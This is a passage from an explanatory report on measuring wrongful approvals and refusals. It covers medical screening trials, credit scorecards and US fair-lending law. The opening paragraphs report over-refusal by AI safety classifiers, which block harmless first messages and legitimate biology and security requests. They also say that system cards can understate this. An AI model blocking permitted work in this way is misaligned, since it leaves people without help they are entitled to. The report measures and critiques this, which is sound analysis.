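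The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports that researchers had harmless first messages blocked. Its headline misapplies the 5% figure to these blocks, when the figure covers sessions in which the safeguards triggered for any reason, including good ones. A rate per session also can't be compared directly with a rate per query. If a session has 20 queries and blocks occur independently, 0.05% per query corresponds to about 1% per session, and 5% per session to about 0.26% per query.

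A fallback, in which the user gets an answer from an older, weaker model, is another outcome that doesn't fit the two-by-two table. Artificial Analysis kept the fallback answers in its score, which measures what a customer gets from the whole product. Vals AI published one score that included them and another that treated every refusal as a failure. Publishing both is more informative because the difference shows how much the older model's answers add to the score.

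System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, can make over-refusal look like a smaller problem than it is for some users. In the June card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported very low rates of over-refusal on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias, but testers met the most refusals in other areas. A biologist could have most of their questions blocked even if the reported rates are accurate.

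In the card for the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic says the classifiers will continue to block some harmless or borderline uses because the model's stronger hacking abilities call for a wider safety margin. The classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. A security team can tell from this which product is likely to interrupt it less. To decide whether Fable 5.1 is worth using, the team would also need to know what share of legitimate security requests the classifiers block, measured on work like its own.

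## Medical screening and diagnosis

We can treat a person being screened as asking for the all-clear. Clearing a patient who has the disease is then a wrongful approval, and recalling a healthy one for more tests is a wrongful refusal. (If we treated the person as asking for a referral, the two names would swap.) Sensitivity is 1 minus the wrongful approval rate, and specificity is 1 minus the wrongful refusal rate.

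Over-refusal benchmarks rarely state how much worse one error is than the other. Medical statisticians have a metric that does, net benefit.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in their 2006 paper *Decision curve analysis*. They start from the threshold probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment, because the threshold depends on how the patient weighs a missed case against a false alarm. If the threshold is $t$, the cost rule gives $R/A = t/(1-t)$.

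To derive net benefit, start with a clinic that clears everyone. Its expected cost per patient is $bA$. If the clinic uses a test instead, the cost is $b\,a\,A + (1-b)\,r\,R$, so the test saves

$$b(1-a)A - (1-b)\,r\,R$$

Dividing by $A$ and replacing $R/A$ with $t/(1-t)$ gives

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$$

where $n$ is the number of patients, true positives are the patients with the disease whom the test flags, and false positives are the healthy patients it flags. Clearing everyone has a net benefit of zero, and a perfect test has a net benefit equal to the base rate.

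The fraction $t/(1-t)$ is the odds of the threshold. At 10% the odds are 1 to 9, so one detected case is worth nine false alarms. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019), a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has this threshold. The threshold also depends on how well the treatment works. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of users. The drug is worth taking only if the risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If it lowered the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

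Vickers and colleagues' main example is a second test for men whose blood has a raised level of PSA, a protein that can indicate prostate cancer. One in ten of these men has a high-grade cancer, the kind that benefits from early treatment. The test has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%. Among 1,000 men it therefore flags 40 of the 100 with high-grade cancer and 90 of the 900 without. At a 10% threshold its net benefit is $40 - 90/9 = 30$ detected cancers per 1,000 men. The table gives the same calculation for other thresholds:

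| Threshold | Value of one detected cancer | Biopsy men who test positive | Biopsy everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 false alarms | 35 | 53 |
| 10% | 9 false alarms | 30 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 false alarms | 17.5 | −125 |

At thresholds of 10% and 20%, using the test is better than biopsying everyone or biopsying nobody. At 5%, biopsying everyone is better than using the test. The two are equal at a threshold of about 6.9%, where a missed cancer counts as 13.5 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Biopsying nobody would have ranked above the test on accuracy, because it is correct for 90% of the men and the test is correct for 85%.

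A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, with a line for each test, one for treating everyone and one for treating nobody. Because doctors already biopsy most men with raised PSA, the benefit may be easier to understand as biopsies avoided. At a 10% threshold, the test spares 810 of 1,000 men an unnecessary biopsy and misses 60 cancers. Counting each missed cancer as nine biopsies leaves a net reduction of 270 biopsies, or 27 per 100 men. Vickers and colleagues also consider a statistical model that combines several markers, for which the net reduction is about 40 per 100.

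Net benefit can also include the burden of the test itself. The researcher asks a doctor for the most patients they would test to find one case if the test were perfectly accurate, then subtracts the reciprocal of that number from the net benefit. If the answer were 100, the PSA follow-up test's net benefit would fall from 30 to 20 per 1,000.

### Thirty-two metrics and an ovarian tumour model

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster et al., *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025) assessed 32 metrics for medical models against two criteria. A metric meets the first if it is "proper", meaning that wrong probabilities cannot score better on average than the right ones. It meets the second if it measures either statistical quality alone or the quality of decisions, with the consequences of errors correctly taken into account. Seventeen metrics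 met both criteria, fourteen met one, and only F1 met neither.

The preprint review *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) recommends that every study report the area under the ROC curve, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the disease. The area under the curve is included only to show how well the model ranks patients, and the review stresses that no value of it is high enough to show that a model is useful.

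Van Calster and colleagues illustrate the metrics with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced surgery, which suits malignant tumours, and a more conservative operation. The usual threshold is 10%. The test data covered 894 women, of whom 434 had malignant tumours. ADNEX's probabilities were too low, with 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted, so the researchers recalibrated them. The counts for the recalibrated model below follow from its published error rates:

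| | Original | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant tumours flagged (of 434) | 414 | 427 |
| Benign tumours flagged (of 460) | 164 | 269 |
| Accuracy | 79% | 69% |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | 0.443 | 0.444 |

Recalibration moved 118 women above the threshold, 13 with malignant tumours and 105 with benign ones. About 11% of them had cancer, just above the 10% risk at which advanced surgery is worthwhile, so net benefit rose very slightly. Accuracy fell by ten percentage points because it gives the 13 corrected errors and the 105 new ones equal weight. A team that selected models by accuracy or F1 would have rejected the recalibrated model, even though its probabilities were better.

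The researchers recalibrated and tested the model on the same women, which slightly overstates the new version's performance. The difference in net benefit between the two versions is also too small to justify choosing one over the other. A comparison with giving everyone advanced surgery, which has a net benefit of 0.428, is more useful. Using the original model instead is equivalent to avoiding about 13 unnecessary advanced operations per 100 women without missing any more cancers.

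### Separate targets for an eye test

Regulators have often judged medical tests by two error rates. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness and is most treatable when found early. IDx-DR is an AI system that examines photographs of a patient's eyes in a primary care clinic and reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy, without requiring a doctor to check the result.

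Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested it on people with diabetes at ten US clinics. Expert photographers also took more detailed images of every participant, and readers at a specialist centre graded those without seeing the AI's output. The trial could succeed only if the system passed separate tests of sensitivity and specificity:

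| | Value to rule out | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The trial requires a system to pass tests of both sensitivity and specificity, so it can't pass by referring everyone or by clearing everyone. Requiring both also makes the trial harder to pass. The researchers planned for at least an 85% chance of passing each test if the system exactly met its targets. The two tests use different patients, so the chance of passing both could be as low as about 72%.

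Abràmoff and colleagues say that the system exceeded its 85% target for sensitivity. The estimate did, but its confidence interval extends down to 81.8%. The trial therefore ruled out a sensitivity of 75%, but not one slightly below 85%. On the trial's main definition of the disease, the system missed 25 of 198 cases. The sensitivity figure doesn't show that only one of those 25 was severe enough to threaten the patient's sight.

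The system also has a third output, for photographs it can't read. The main analysis left out the 33 people who got this result, 10 of whom had the disease. Referring them all would give an observed sensitivity of 88.0% and a specificity of 86.3%, while clearing them all would give 83.2% and 89.9%. Another 40 people had no complete grade from the specialist centre. Even if the AI had been wrong about all of them, sensitivity would have been 80.7%, well above 75%.

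The US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR in 2018, partly because of these results. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to diagnose without a clinician interpreting the image. IDx, the maker, funded the trial, but an outside contractor held the locked system and kept the company away from it until the trial ended. Companies still test newer systems for the same grade of disease. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026), the makers of AEYE-DS describe three trials with more than 1,200 patients.

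Van Calster and colleagues object to minimum sensitivities because, like other caps on one type of error, they imply a relative weight for the two errors that varies with the model and the patients. The retinopathy trial's limits have a similar weakness. A system with 99% sensitivity and 76% specificity would have failed the trial, but at a base rate of 19% it would be better than IDx-DR if a missed case were more than about 5 times as bad as an unnecessary referral.

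Once someone has chosen a threshold, they can calculate net benefit from the trial's two rates. At the same base rate, IDx-DR is better than referring everyone unless a missed case is more than about 29 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. In practice, referring everyone works less well than this comparison assumes, because fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. But people flagged by the AI may also miss their appointments, and the trial measured only detection.

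### The MASAI trial of breast screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether AI could reduce that work without missing more cancers. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

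In the AI group, a system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those scoring 10, and one read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images. Radiologists made every decision about whether to recall a woman, so the AI determined only whether a mammogram got a second reading. They often disagreed with the AI. The instructions were to recall the women with the very highest scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but Hernström and colleagues report that radiologists recalled only 38.9% of them.

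The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, those that doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, published these results in January 2026. The table combines both reports:

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
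| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with 44% fewer readings. A higher detection rate usually has to be weighed against extra false alarms, but AI-supported reading produced only seven more.

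The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. Their rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. This result met the trial's preset standard for accepting AI-supported reading, which was to rule out an increase of 20% or more, but it did not show that the rate had fallen. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presented the 12% as an established reduction.

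A health service may still have good reason to adopt the system. Vickers and colleagues argue that someone who has to choose should take the option with the highest expected benefit, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. They compare this to choosing the bus route with the shorter average journey. The best estimate is that there are fewer interval cancers with AI, and it also saves radiologists' time. But the results come from one region, one brand of mammography machine and one AI system, in a country that recalls unusually few women.

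### Why a higher detection rate can mislead

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms. Finding one is overdiagnosis, and it can expose a healthy person to surgery or other treatment that can't benefit them. The pathology report still confirms a cancer, so the case counts as a success in the detection rate.

This is hard to rule out given the MASAI figures. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but the published rates imply only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group). Counting both kinds, the totals are 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, and the gap of 65 is larger than chance would usually produce.

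Many of the other 65 cancers may have undetected counterparts in the control group. Finding such cancers earlier is the purpose of screening. Others may be overdiagnosed. The next screening round could help separate the two explanations, because early detection should leave fewer cancers for that round to find.

The results by cancer type were mixed. Compared with the control group, AI-supported reading found no more low-grade in situ cancers, the early growths most likely to be overdiagnosed, and more triple-negative cancers, an aggressive kind (16 versus 6). But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade. The two groups had about the same number of cancers at stage 2 or above (73 and 76).

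In the extreme case that all 65 would have been harmless, those women should count as false alarms. AI-supported reading would then have made 11 more useful detections and 72 more false alarms than standard reading, and 65 of those false alarms could have led to treatment. Its sensitivity would fall from 80.5% to about 77%. This assumption is probably far too pessimistic, but sensitivity and net benefit, as usually calculated, are the same under it as under the most optimistic one, because both measures count every confirmed cancer as a useful detection.

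Verification bias is another problem. It arises when patients whom a test flags are more likely to get the follow-up that establishes the truth. Suppose that 100 patients have a disease and a test flags 80 of them. If nobody follows up the patients it cleared, the clinic knows of no missed cases and the test appears to have a sensitivity of 100%. If 10 of the 20 missed patients later develop symptoms and get a diagnosis, the figure becomes 80 out of 90, or 89%. The true figure is 80%. (Lenders have the opposite gap, because they learn the outcomes only for the applicants they accept.)

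The retinopathy trial largely avoided this bias by photographing every participant for the specialist centre, whatever the AI's output. This is harder when the definitive test is a biopsy. In *A panel of kallikrein markers can reduce unnecessary biopsy for prostate cancer*, some men with raised PSA had not had a biopsy, so the researchers had to examine how much that might have affected their results. In MASAI, researchers could not biopsy the women cleared by screening, but some of the missed cancers later appeared as interval cancers. The 2025 report was published too early to include these, so it could compare detection rates but not sensitivity.

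A researcher can also give the definitive test to a random sample of cleared patients, although the sample must be large if the disease is rare. Suppose a screening test clears 10,000 people, 20 of whom have the disease. A random sample of 1,000 of them would include only about two people with the disease, too few to estimate precisely how many cases the screening test missed.

Detection rates also depend on how common the disease is. A test with 70% sensitivity detects 7 cases per 1,000 people where 10 per 1,000 have the disease. A test with 90% sensitivity detects only 5.4 per 1,000 where 6 per 1,000 have it. This doesn't affect MASAI's comparison, because both groups came from the same population, but it could distort a ranking of detection rates from different trials.

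A similar change can occur between a trial and a clinic. Nearly half of the women in the ADNEX data had malignant tumours, because all of them were already scheduled for surgery. Of the women the model flagged, 72% had cancer. In a clinic where 10% of tumours were malignant, only about 23% of its warnings would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. The retinopathy trial recruited extra people with high blood sugar to get enough cases. About 24% of the people who could be fully analysed had the disease, compared with 19% of the 500 recruited without this step.

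Flores and colleagues propose reweighting the test cases to match the clinic's base rate, and averaging the score over a range of rates if the exact rate is unknown. Like Elkan's correction, this assumes that only the base rate has changed, which may not be true. The retinopathy system had a sensitivity of 87% in the clinics, whereas an almost identical version had 97% on a laboratory dataset. Adjusting for the base rate would not have predicted this drop. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute it to clinic staff with four hours' training taking the photographs, the specialist centre using more detailed images to establish the correct diagnoses, and the trial's patients being less selected.

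### Patients with different preferences

Using a single threshold treats all patients as if they weigh the two errors the same way. A man with young children may want a biopsy even if his risk of prostate cancer is small, while an older man may prefer to avoid one. Flores and colleagues note that treatment can cause erectile dysfunction, and men disagree about how bad that is compared with a higher risk of death. A net benefit calculated at a 10% threshold is correct only for patients who would choose that threshold.

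The usual reply is that researchers should calculate net benefit across all reasonable thresholds. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* recommends a decision curve because it is subjective how many false alarms one detected case is worth. If one model has the highest net benefit throughout the range, patients can disagree about the threshold and still agree on the model. For ADNEX, clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%, and throughout that range using the model was better than giving everyone, or no one, advanced surgery.

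The reply is convincing when one option is best across the whole range, but it doesn't settle the choice when the lines cross within that range, as they do at 6.9% in the PSA example. A man with a 5% threshold should have the biopsy without the extra test, and a man with a 10% threshold should have the test first. *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve* proposes summarising the whole curve in one number, but any such average can favour a model that is worse for a minority of patients. If a study reports where the lines cross, doctors can at least see which patients the model would not help.

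Someone also has to decide which thresholds are reasonable. For finding high-grade prostate cancer, Vickers and colleagues set the upper limit at 20%, because they think nobody should demand a higher risk before accepting a biopsy. The kallikrein study used a range of 10% to 40% for prostate cancer of any grade. The difference makes sense, since many low-grade cancers need no treatment, but researchers chose the limits in both cases. Clinicians chose ADNEX's range, and patients might well have chosen a wider one.

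Choosing a model for its performance across many thresholds helps individual patients only if they can act on their own threshold. A doctor can tell a woman that her risk is 8% according to ADNEX and discuss which operation she prefers. IDx-DR had a fixed threshold in its trial and reported only whether it had detected the disease. A patient unusually afraid of blindness could not have lowered the threshold, and would have had to ask for a referral despite a negative result.

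## Consumer credit

Like the makers of the retinopathy system, lenders usually apply one threshold to everybody, but lenders can express most of their own costs in money. A loan application counts as forbidden here if the applicant would default, so a wrongful approval is a loan that goes bad, and a wrongful refusal turns away someone who would have repaid.

### Scorecards and cut-offs

A scorecard is a model that turns an applicant's details, such as income, debts and missed payments, into a score. The lender estimates the applicant's probability of default from how often past borrowers with that score defaulted, and approves the application if the probability is below a cut-off.

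Suppose that a repaid loan earns the lender 1,000 dollars, a default loses 5,000 and a refusal earns nothing. Approving an applicant with default probability $p$ then earns, on average,

$$1{,}000(1-p) - 5{,}000p$$

This is positive when $p$ is below 1/6, or about 16.7%, the threshold that the cost rule gives for a cost ratio of 5.

The German credit dataset, a public set of 1,000 loan applicants, comes with the same 5-to-1 ratio. The developers of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, use it in *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*. They trained a model on three quarters of the applicants and tested it on the rest, 175 good risks and 75 bad ones. The table gives total costs on the test set, in multiples of one wrongful refusal:

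| Policy | Cost |
|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 375 |
| Model with a 50% cut-off | 232 |
| Refuse everyone | 175 |
| Model with the cut-off chosen to minimise cost | 134 |

At the software's default cut-off of 50%, the model did worse than refusing every applicant. A comment in the code gives the right cut-off for a calibrated model as 1/5, but the formula gives 1/6. The search for the lowest-cost cut-off found 2%, far below either, which suggests that the model was overconfident and gave many future defaulters a very low probability of default.

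Lenders often choose a cut-off from a strategy curve, which plots the share of applicants they would approve against the default rate among those approved. Suppose that 10,000 people apply, 1,000 of whom would default, and that two scorecards each sort them into three bands:

| Risk band | Applicants | Defaulters, scorecard X | Defaulters, scorecard Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5,000 | 50 | 200 |
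| Middle | 3,000 | 450 | 200 |
| Highest | 2,000 | 500 | 600 |

With the same profit and loss per loan as before, three points on each curve are:

| Lender approves | X: default rate | X: profit | Y: default rate | Y: profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest band | 1% | $4.7m | 4% | $3.8m |
| Lowest two bands | 6.25% | $5.0m | 5% | $5.6m |
| Everyone | 10% | $4.0m | 10% | $4.0m |

Approving everyone still makes money, because the average default rate is below one in six. But the lender loses 1.0 million dollars on the highest band with X and 1.6 million with Y. The one-in-six rule applies to each applicant, so even when the average is below that threshold, the loans can include a group that the lender should have refused.

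### Gini, Kolmogorov-Smirnov and profit

Credit analysts mostly report the Gini coefficient, which is the area under the ROC curve on a different scale:

$$\text{Gini} = 2 \times \text{AUC} - 1$$

Lenders use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. They also use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap at any cut-off between the share of good payers approved and the share of defaulters approved.

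Scorecard X has a higher Gini than scorecard Y (0.57 against 0.49) and a higher Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic (0.50 against 0.44). With either scorecard, the lender earns the most by approving the two lowest-risk bands, but it earns 600,000 dollars more with Y. X has a high Gini because it identifies the very safest applicants well, and the lender would approve them anyway. Y puts more of the defaulters in the band that the lender refuses.

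The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic can also lead a lender to choose the wrong cut-off. For X, it reaches its maximum of 0.50 when the lender approves only the lowest-risk band, which earns 300,000 dollars less than approving the two lowest. At a default rate of 10%, maximising the statistic amounts to assuming that approving a borrower who defaults costs nine times as much as rejecting one who would repay, but for this lender it costs only five times as much.

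Lenders and their suppliers also quote approvals at constant loss, the share of applicants that a scorecard can approve while the default rate among those approved stays at a fixed limit. This measure is closer to a business decision, but which scorecard does better depends on the limit. At a 5% limit, Y can approve 80% of applicants and X 70%, but at 4%, X can approve about 64% and Y 50%.

A lender that knows its intended cut-off can simply compare profits there. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, use a formula that simplifies to

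$$\text{profit per loan} = L\big[(1+i)(1-p\lambda) - 1\big]$$

where $L$ is the amount lent, $i$ the interest rate and $\lambda$ the share of the debt that the lender loses in a default. On their average loan, 375 dollars at 17.33%, the break-even default probability is about 30% if the lender loses half of the debt and 15% if it loses everything. The formula leaves out staff and funding costs, so the true break-even points would be lower.

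Lenders rarely know $\lambda$ in advance. Expected maximum profit finds the best cut-off for each plausible value of $\lambda$ and averages the resulting profits. This slightly overstates a scorecard's profit, because it assumes that the lender will know $\lambda$ when it sets the cut-off.

### The missing outcomes

Calculating all of the figures for X and Y requires knowing which of the 10,000 applicants would default, and a real lender doesn't know that. If it uses scorecard Y and approves the lowest two bands, it eventually learns that 7,600 of these 8,000 borrowers repaid and 400 defaulted, but it learns nothing about the 2,000 applicants it refused.

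If all 2,000 refused applicants would have repaid, the wrongful refusal rate is 2,000 in 9,600, or 20.8%. If none would have, it is zero. The wrongful approval rate could be anything from 16.7% to 100%, because the lender doesn't know how many defaulters it turned away. In this example, the true wrongful refusal rate is 15.6% and the true wrongful approval rate is 40%. Appeals can expose mistakes by health insurers, but they help less here because a refused applicant can't prove that they would have repaid.

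The gap also affects the next scorecard. The lender trains it on the 8,000 known outcomes and tests it on other applicants whom the old scorecard approved. But the lender will use the new scorecard on every applicant, and it may approve some whom the old one would have refused. The test includes no such people, so it can't show whether they would repay.

Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender for whom about 70% of applicants were bad risks. A test on previously accepted applicants predicted a default rate of 1.4% among future approvals, and the actual rate was 21%. That case is extreme, but the researchers also had a rare sample of real loans that Monedo, an online lender, had approved at random. For Monedo, the usual test on previously accepted applicants misjudged the AUC by about 0.12, or 0.25 on the Gini scale.

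An error of that size is nearly seven times the AUC gain from the best training method. It may have little effect on how scorecards rank if the test is off by a similar amount for each one, but it makes the Gini a poor guide to future losses.

### Reject inference

Reject inference means estimating how refused applicants would have behaved and using the estimates to train or test a scorecard. The simplest methods assume that refusal depended only on information in the lender's records. Two people with identical records would then be equally likely to repay even if the lender approved one and refused the other.

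This assumption fails if staff override the scorecard for reasons they don't record. For example, an employee may refuse an applicant because of a court judgment that isn't in the model's data. Refused applicants would then be riskier than accepted ones with the same recorded data. The lender couldn't detect this from its own records, which don't include the judgment.

Kozodoi's team trained scorecards using several methods of accounting for refused applicants, and tested them on Monedo's randomly approved loans. A "hard cut-off" uses the existing model to label each refused applicant as a defaulter or a good payer. Parcelling labels some of the refused applicants in each score band as defaulters. An analyst has to guess the default rate, which is usually set higher than the rate among accepted applicants in the same band. Reweighting gives more weight to the accepted applicants who most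 resemble refused ones. The team's own method labels only a small, carefully selected set of refused applicants.

The table gives default rates at approval rates similar to Monedo's, which were between 20% and 40%. The last column applies the profit formula to a $375 loan, assuming the lender loses half of the debt in a default.

| Treatment of refused applicants | Gini | Default rate among approvals | Profit per loan |
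|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.597 | 23.9% | $12.45 |
| Label them all as defaulters | 0.335 | 31.4% | −$4.11 |
| Hard cut-off | 0.607 | 24.6% | $10.91 |
| Parcelling | 0.608 | 24.0% | $12.28 |
| Reweighting | 0.608 | 23.5% | $13.38 |
| Selective labelling | 0.633 | 22.1% | $16.35 |

The hard cut-off gives a higher Gini than ignoring refused applicants but earns about 12% less per loan, so the conflict between Gini and earnings also occurs with real borrowers. Most of the reject inference methods hardly improve on ignoring refused applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that reject inference is difficult and brings modest gains, and they criticise the many earlier studies that tested it only on accepted applicants.

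Some statistical models represent the lender's decision and the borrower's repayment together to allow for hidden reasons. In the simulations, one such model did better than selective labelling only when staff overrode more than about a fifth of the scorecard's decisions, and it did very badly when they overrode few.

Improving how credit models were tested helped more than improving how they were trained. The testing method gives each refused applicant a default probability, usually from the current scorecard, and uses it to draw a random outcome. It then calculates the metric for accepted and refused applicants together, and repeats the process many times. On Monedo's loans, this cut the error in AUC from 0.12 to 0.01.

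Circularity is a concern, since a new scorecard may look better simply because it agrees with the old one. In the simulations, however, even very inaccurate probabilities gave better estimates than leaving refused applicants out. The financial benefit is less certain. Kozodoi and colleagues estimate it at up to 5.67 cents per dollar lent, but also at $29.27 on a $375 loan, or nearly 8 cents per dollar.

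*Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) offers a rougher check that doesn't require outcomes for refused applicants. A corrected scorecard does better on its "kickout" measure when it removes known defaulters, rather than known good payers, from the group it would approve.

### Approving some refusals at random

A lender can also find out directly by approving a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. Suppose the lender with scorecard Y approves 200 of the 2,000 people it would refuse. On average, 140 repay and 60 default, so the lender loses $160,000, about 3% of its profit. The experiment narrows the range for the wrongful refusal rate from 0–20.8% to about 14–17%.

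The lender can reduce the cost by making smaller loans or by sampling mostly from applicants just above the cut-off, where the decision is most doubtful. If it samples unevenly, it has to correct the estimate for this, and it learns little about any group it leaves out. The experiment also harms the 60 people who default, through debt collection and damaged credit records, so a lender should be reluctant to include applicants who are very likely to default.

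### Upstart's 27% more approvals

In 2017 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gave Upstart, an online lender, a "no-action letter" about how fair-lending law applied to its model. The model used machine learning and unusual data such as education and employment history. As a condition, Upstart had to compare the model with a more traditional one. The bureau published the results in 2019 in *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than the traditional model, and the average annual percentage rate on its approved loans was 16% lower.

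The account gives no loss rate for either model, so it does not show that Upstart approved 27% more applicants at the same loss rate. Moving the cut-off on a single scorecard could produce the same increase. If scorecard X went from approving 63% of applicants to 80%, approvals would rise by 27% and the default rate among them would go from 3.9% to 6.25%. The lower interest rates suggest that Upstart expected its borrowers to be reasonably safe, but without loss rates we can't tell whether they were.

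Upstart also built the hypothetical model used for comparison, and the bureau didn't replicate the simulations. A weaker comparison model would make the gain look larger. The 27% gain is relative, so approvals could have risen from 10% of applicants to 12.7%, or from 60% to 76%. The figure also combines the effects of the new data and machine learning, so another lender can't tell which to copy.

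Upstart announced the result as "according to the CFPB", which made its own simulation sound like a regulator's finding. To support a claim of constant loss, Upstart would have needed to publish both cut-offs and the default rates at each, after tracking loans long enough for borrowers to default.

### The applicant's costs

The 1,000 and 5,000 dollars in the cost matrix are the lender's. Let a loan be worth $G$ to an applicant who repays it, and let a default cost the applicant $D$. If the lender counted both sides equally, it would approve when

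$$p < \frac{1{,}000 + G}{6{,}000 + G + D}$$

Suppose a loan pays for a car that the borrower needs to get to work, so that $G$ is 2,000 dollars and $D$ is 4,000 dollars. The cut-off rises from 16.7% to 25%. If the loan is worth only 500 dollars to the borrower and a default would cost them 10,000 dollars, the cut-off falls to about 9%.

A loan can harm the borrower even if it is repaid, and a profit measure won't distinguish it from a repaid loan that helps. Counting the applicant's interests can therefore justify more refusals as well as fewer.

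### Unequal wrongful refusals

A scorecard can apply the same rule to everyone and still make more mistakes about some groups. Suppose 1,000 applicants have long credit histories and 1,000 have short ones, and that 100 in each group would default. The scorecard is calibrated for both groups. It gives 800 people with long histories a 4% risk of default and the other 200 a 34% risk. It has less information about people with short histories, so it gives 500 of them a 2% risk, 300 a 17% risk and 200 a 19.5% risk.

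| | Long histories | Short histories |
|---|---|---|
| Approved at a 16.7% cut-off | 800 | 500 |
| Good payers refused | 132 | 410 |
| Wrongful refusal rate | 14.7% | 45.6% |
| Wrongful refusal rate at an 18% cut-off | 14.7% | 17.9% |

The two groups are equally likely to repay, but the lender is three times as likely to turn away good payers with short histories. Raising the cut-off to 18% for everybody removes most of the gap and costs the lender only 6,000 dollars, because income from the 300 extra borrowers almost covers the losses on them. The cost is low here because so many people with short histories fall just above the original cut-off. Elsewhere, the lender might need better data, such as rent payment records.

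Measuring this gap requires outcomes for refused applicants in each group, so most public evidence uses refusal rates instead. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, cites a finding that US mortgage lenders refuse applicants of colour more often than white applicants regardless of credit score, income and loan size. The finding is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how many refused applicants would have repaid. Upstart's fair-lending results have the same limitation, since they compared approval rates and prices between groups, and the CFPB's account gives no wrongful refusal rates.

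### United States law in late 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require US lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse an application. In 2022 the CFPB told lenders not to use algorithms so complex that they couldn't give those reasons, as ABA Banking Journal reported in *CFPB to lenders* (2022). A 2023 circular dealt with lenders who used AI and picked reasons from a sample checklist that didn't fit the case.

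The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. This removed its interpretation of the duty but not the duty itself, and its page on *12 CFR Part 1002* still lists notices of refusal among the subjects Regulation B covers. A stated reason helps an applicant correct a false record, but it doesn't reveal most wrongful refusals, because "too much existing debt" can be the true reason a scorecard rejected someone who would have repaid.

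The law on group disparities has changed more. From 1977, Regulation B contained an "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group and had no legitimate business justification. In April 2026 the CFPB removed the test and stated that the Act does not recognise this kind of liability, known as disparate impact. The change took effect on July 21, 2026, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Intentional discrimination is still illegal.

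Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others filed the first in Washington in May 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor points out that they didn't ask the court to suspend the rule, so lenders are subject to it unless a court sets it aside. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development group filed the second in October.

Lenders still have reasons to test for disparities. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general have promised to keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending. New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports the association's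 argument that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions. That could happen, but as the example above shows, a lender can sometimes reduce a disparity with one change that applies to everyone.

### European Union law

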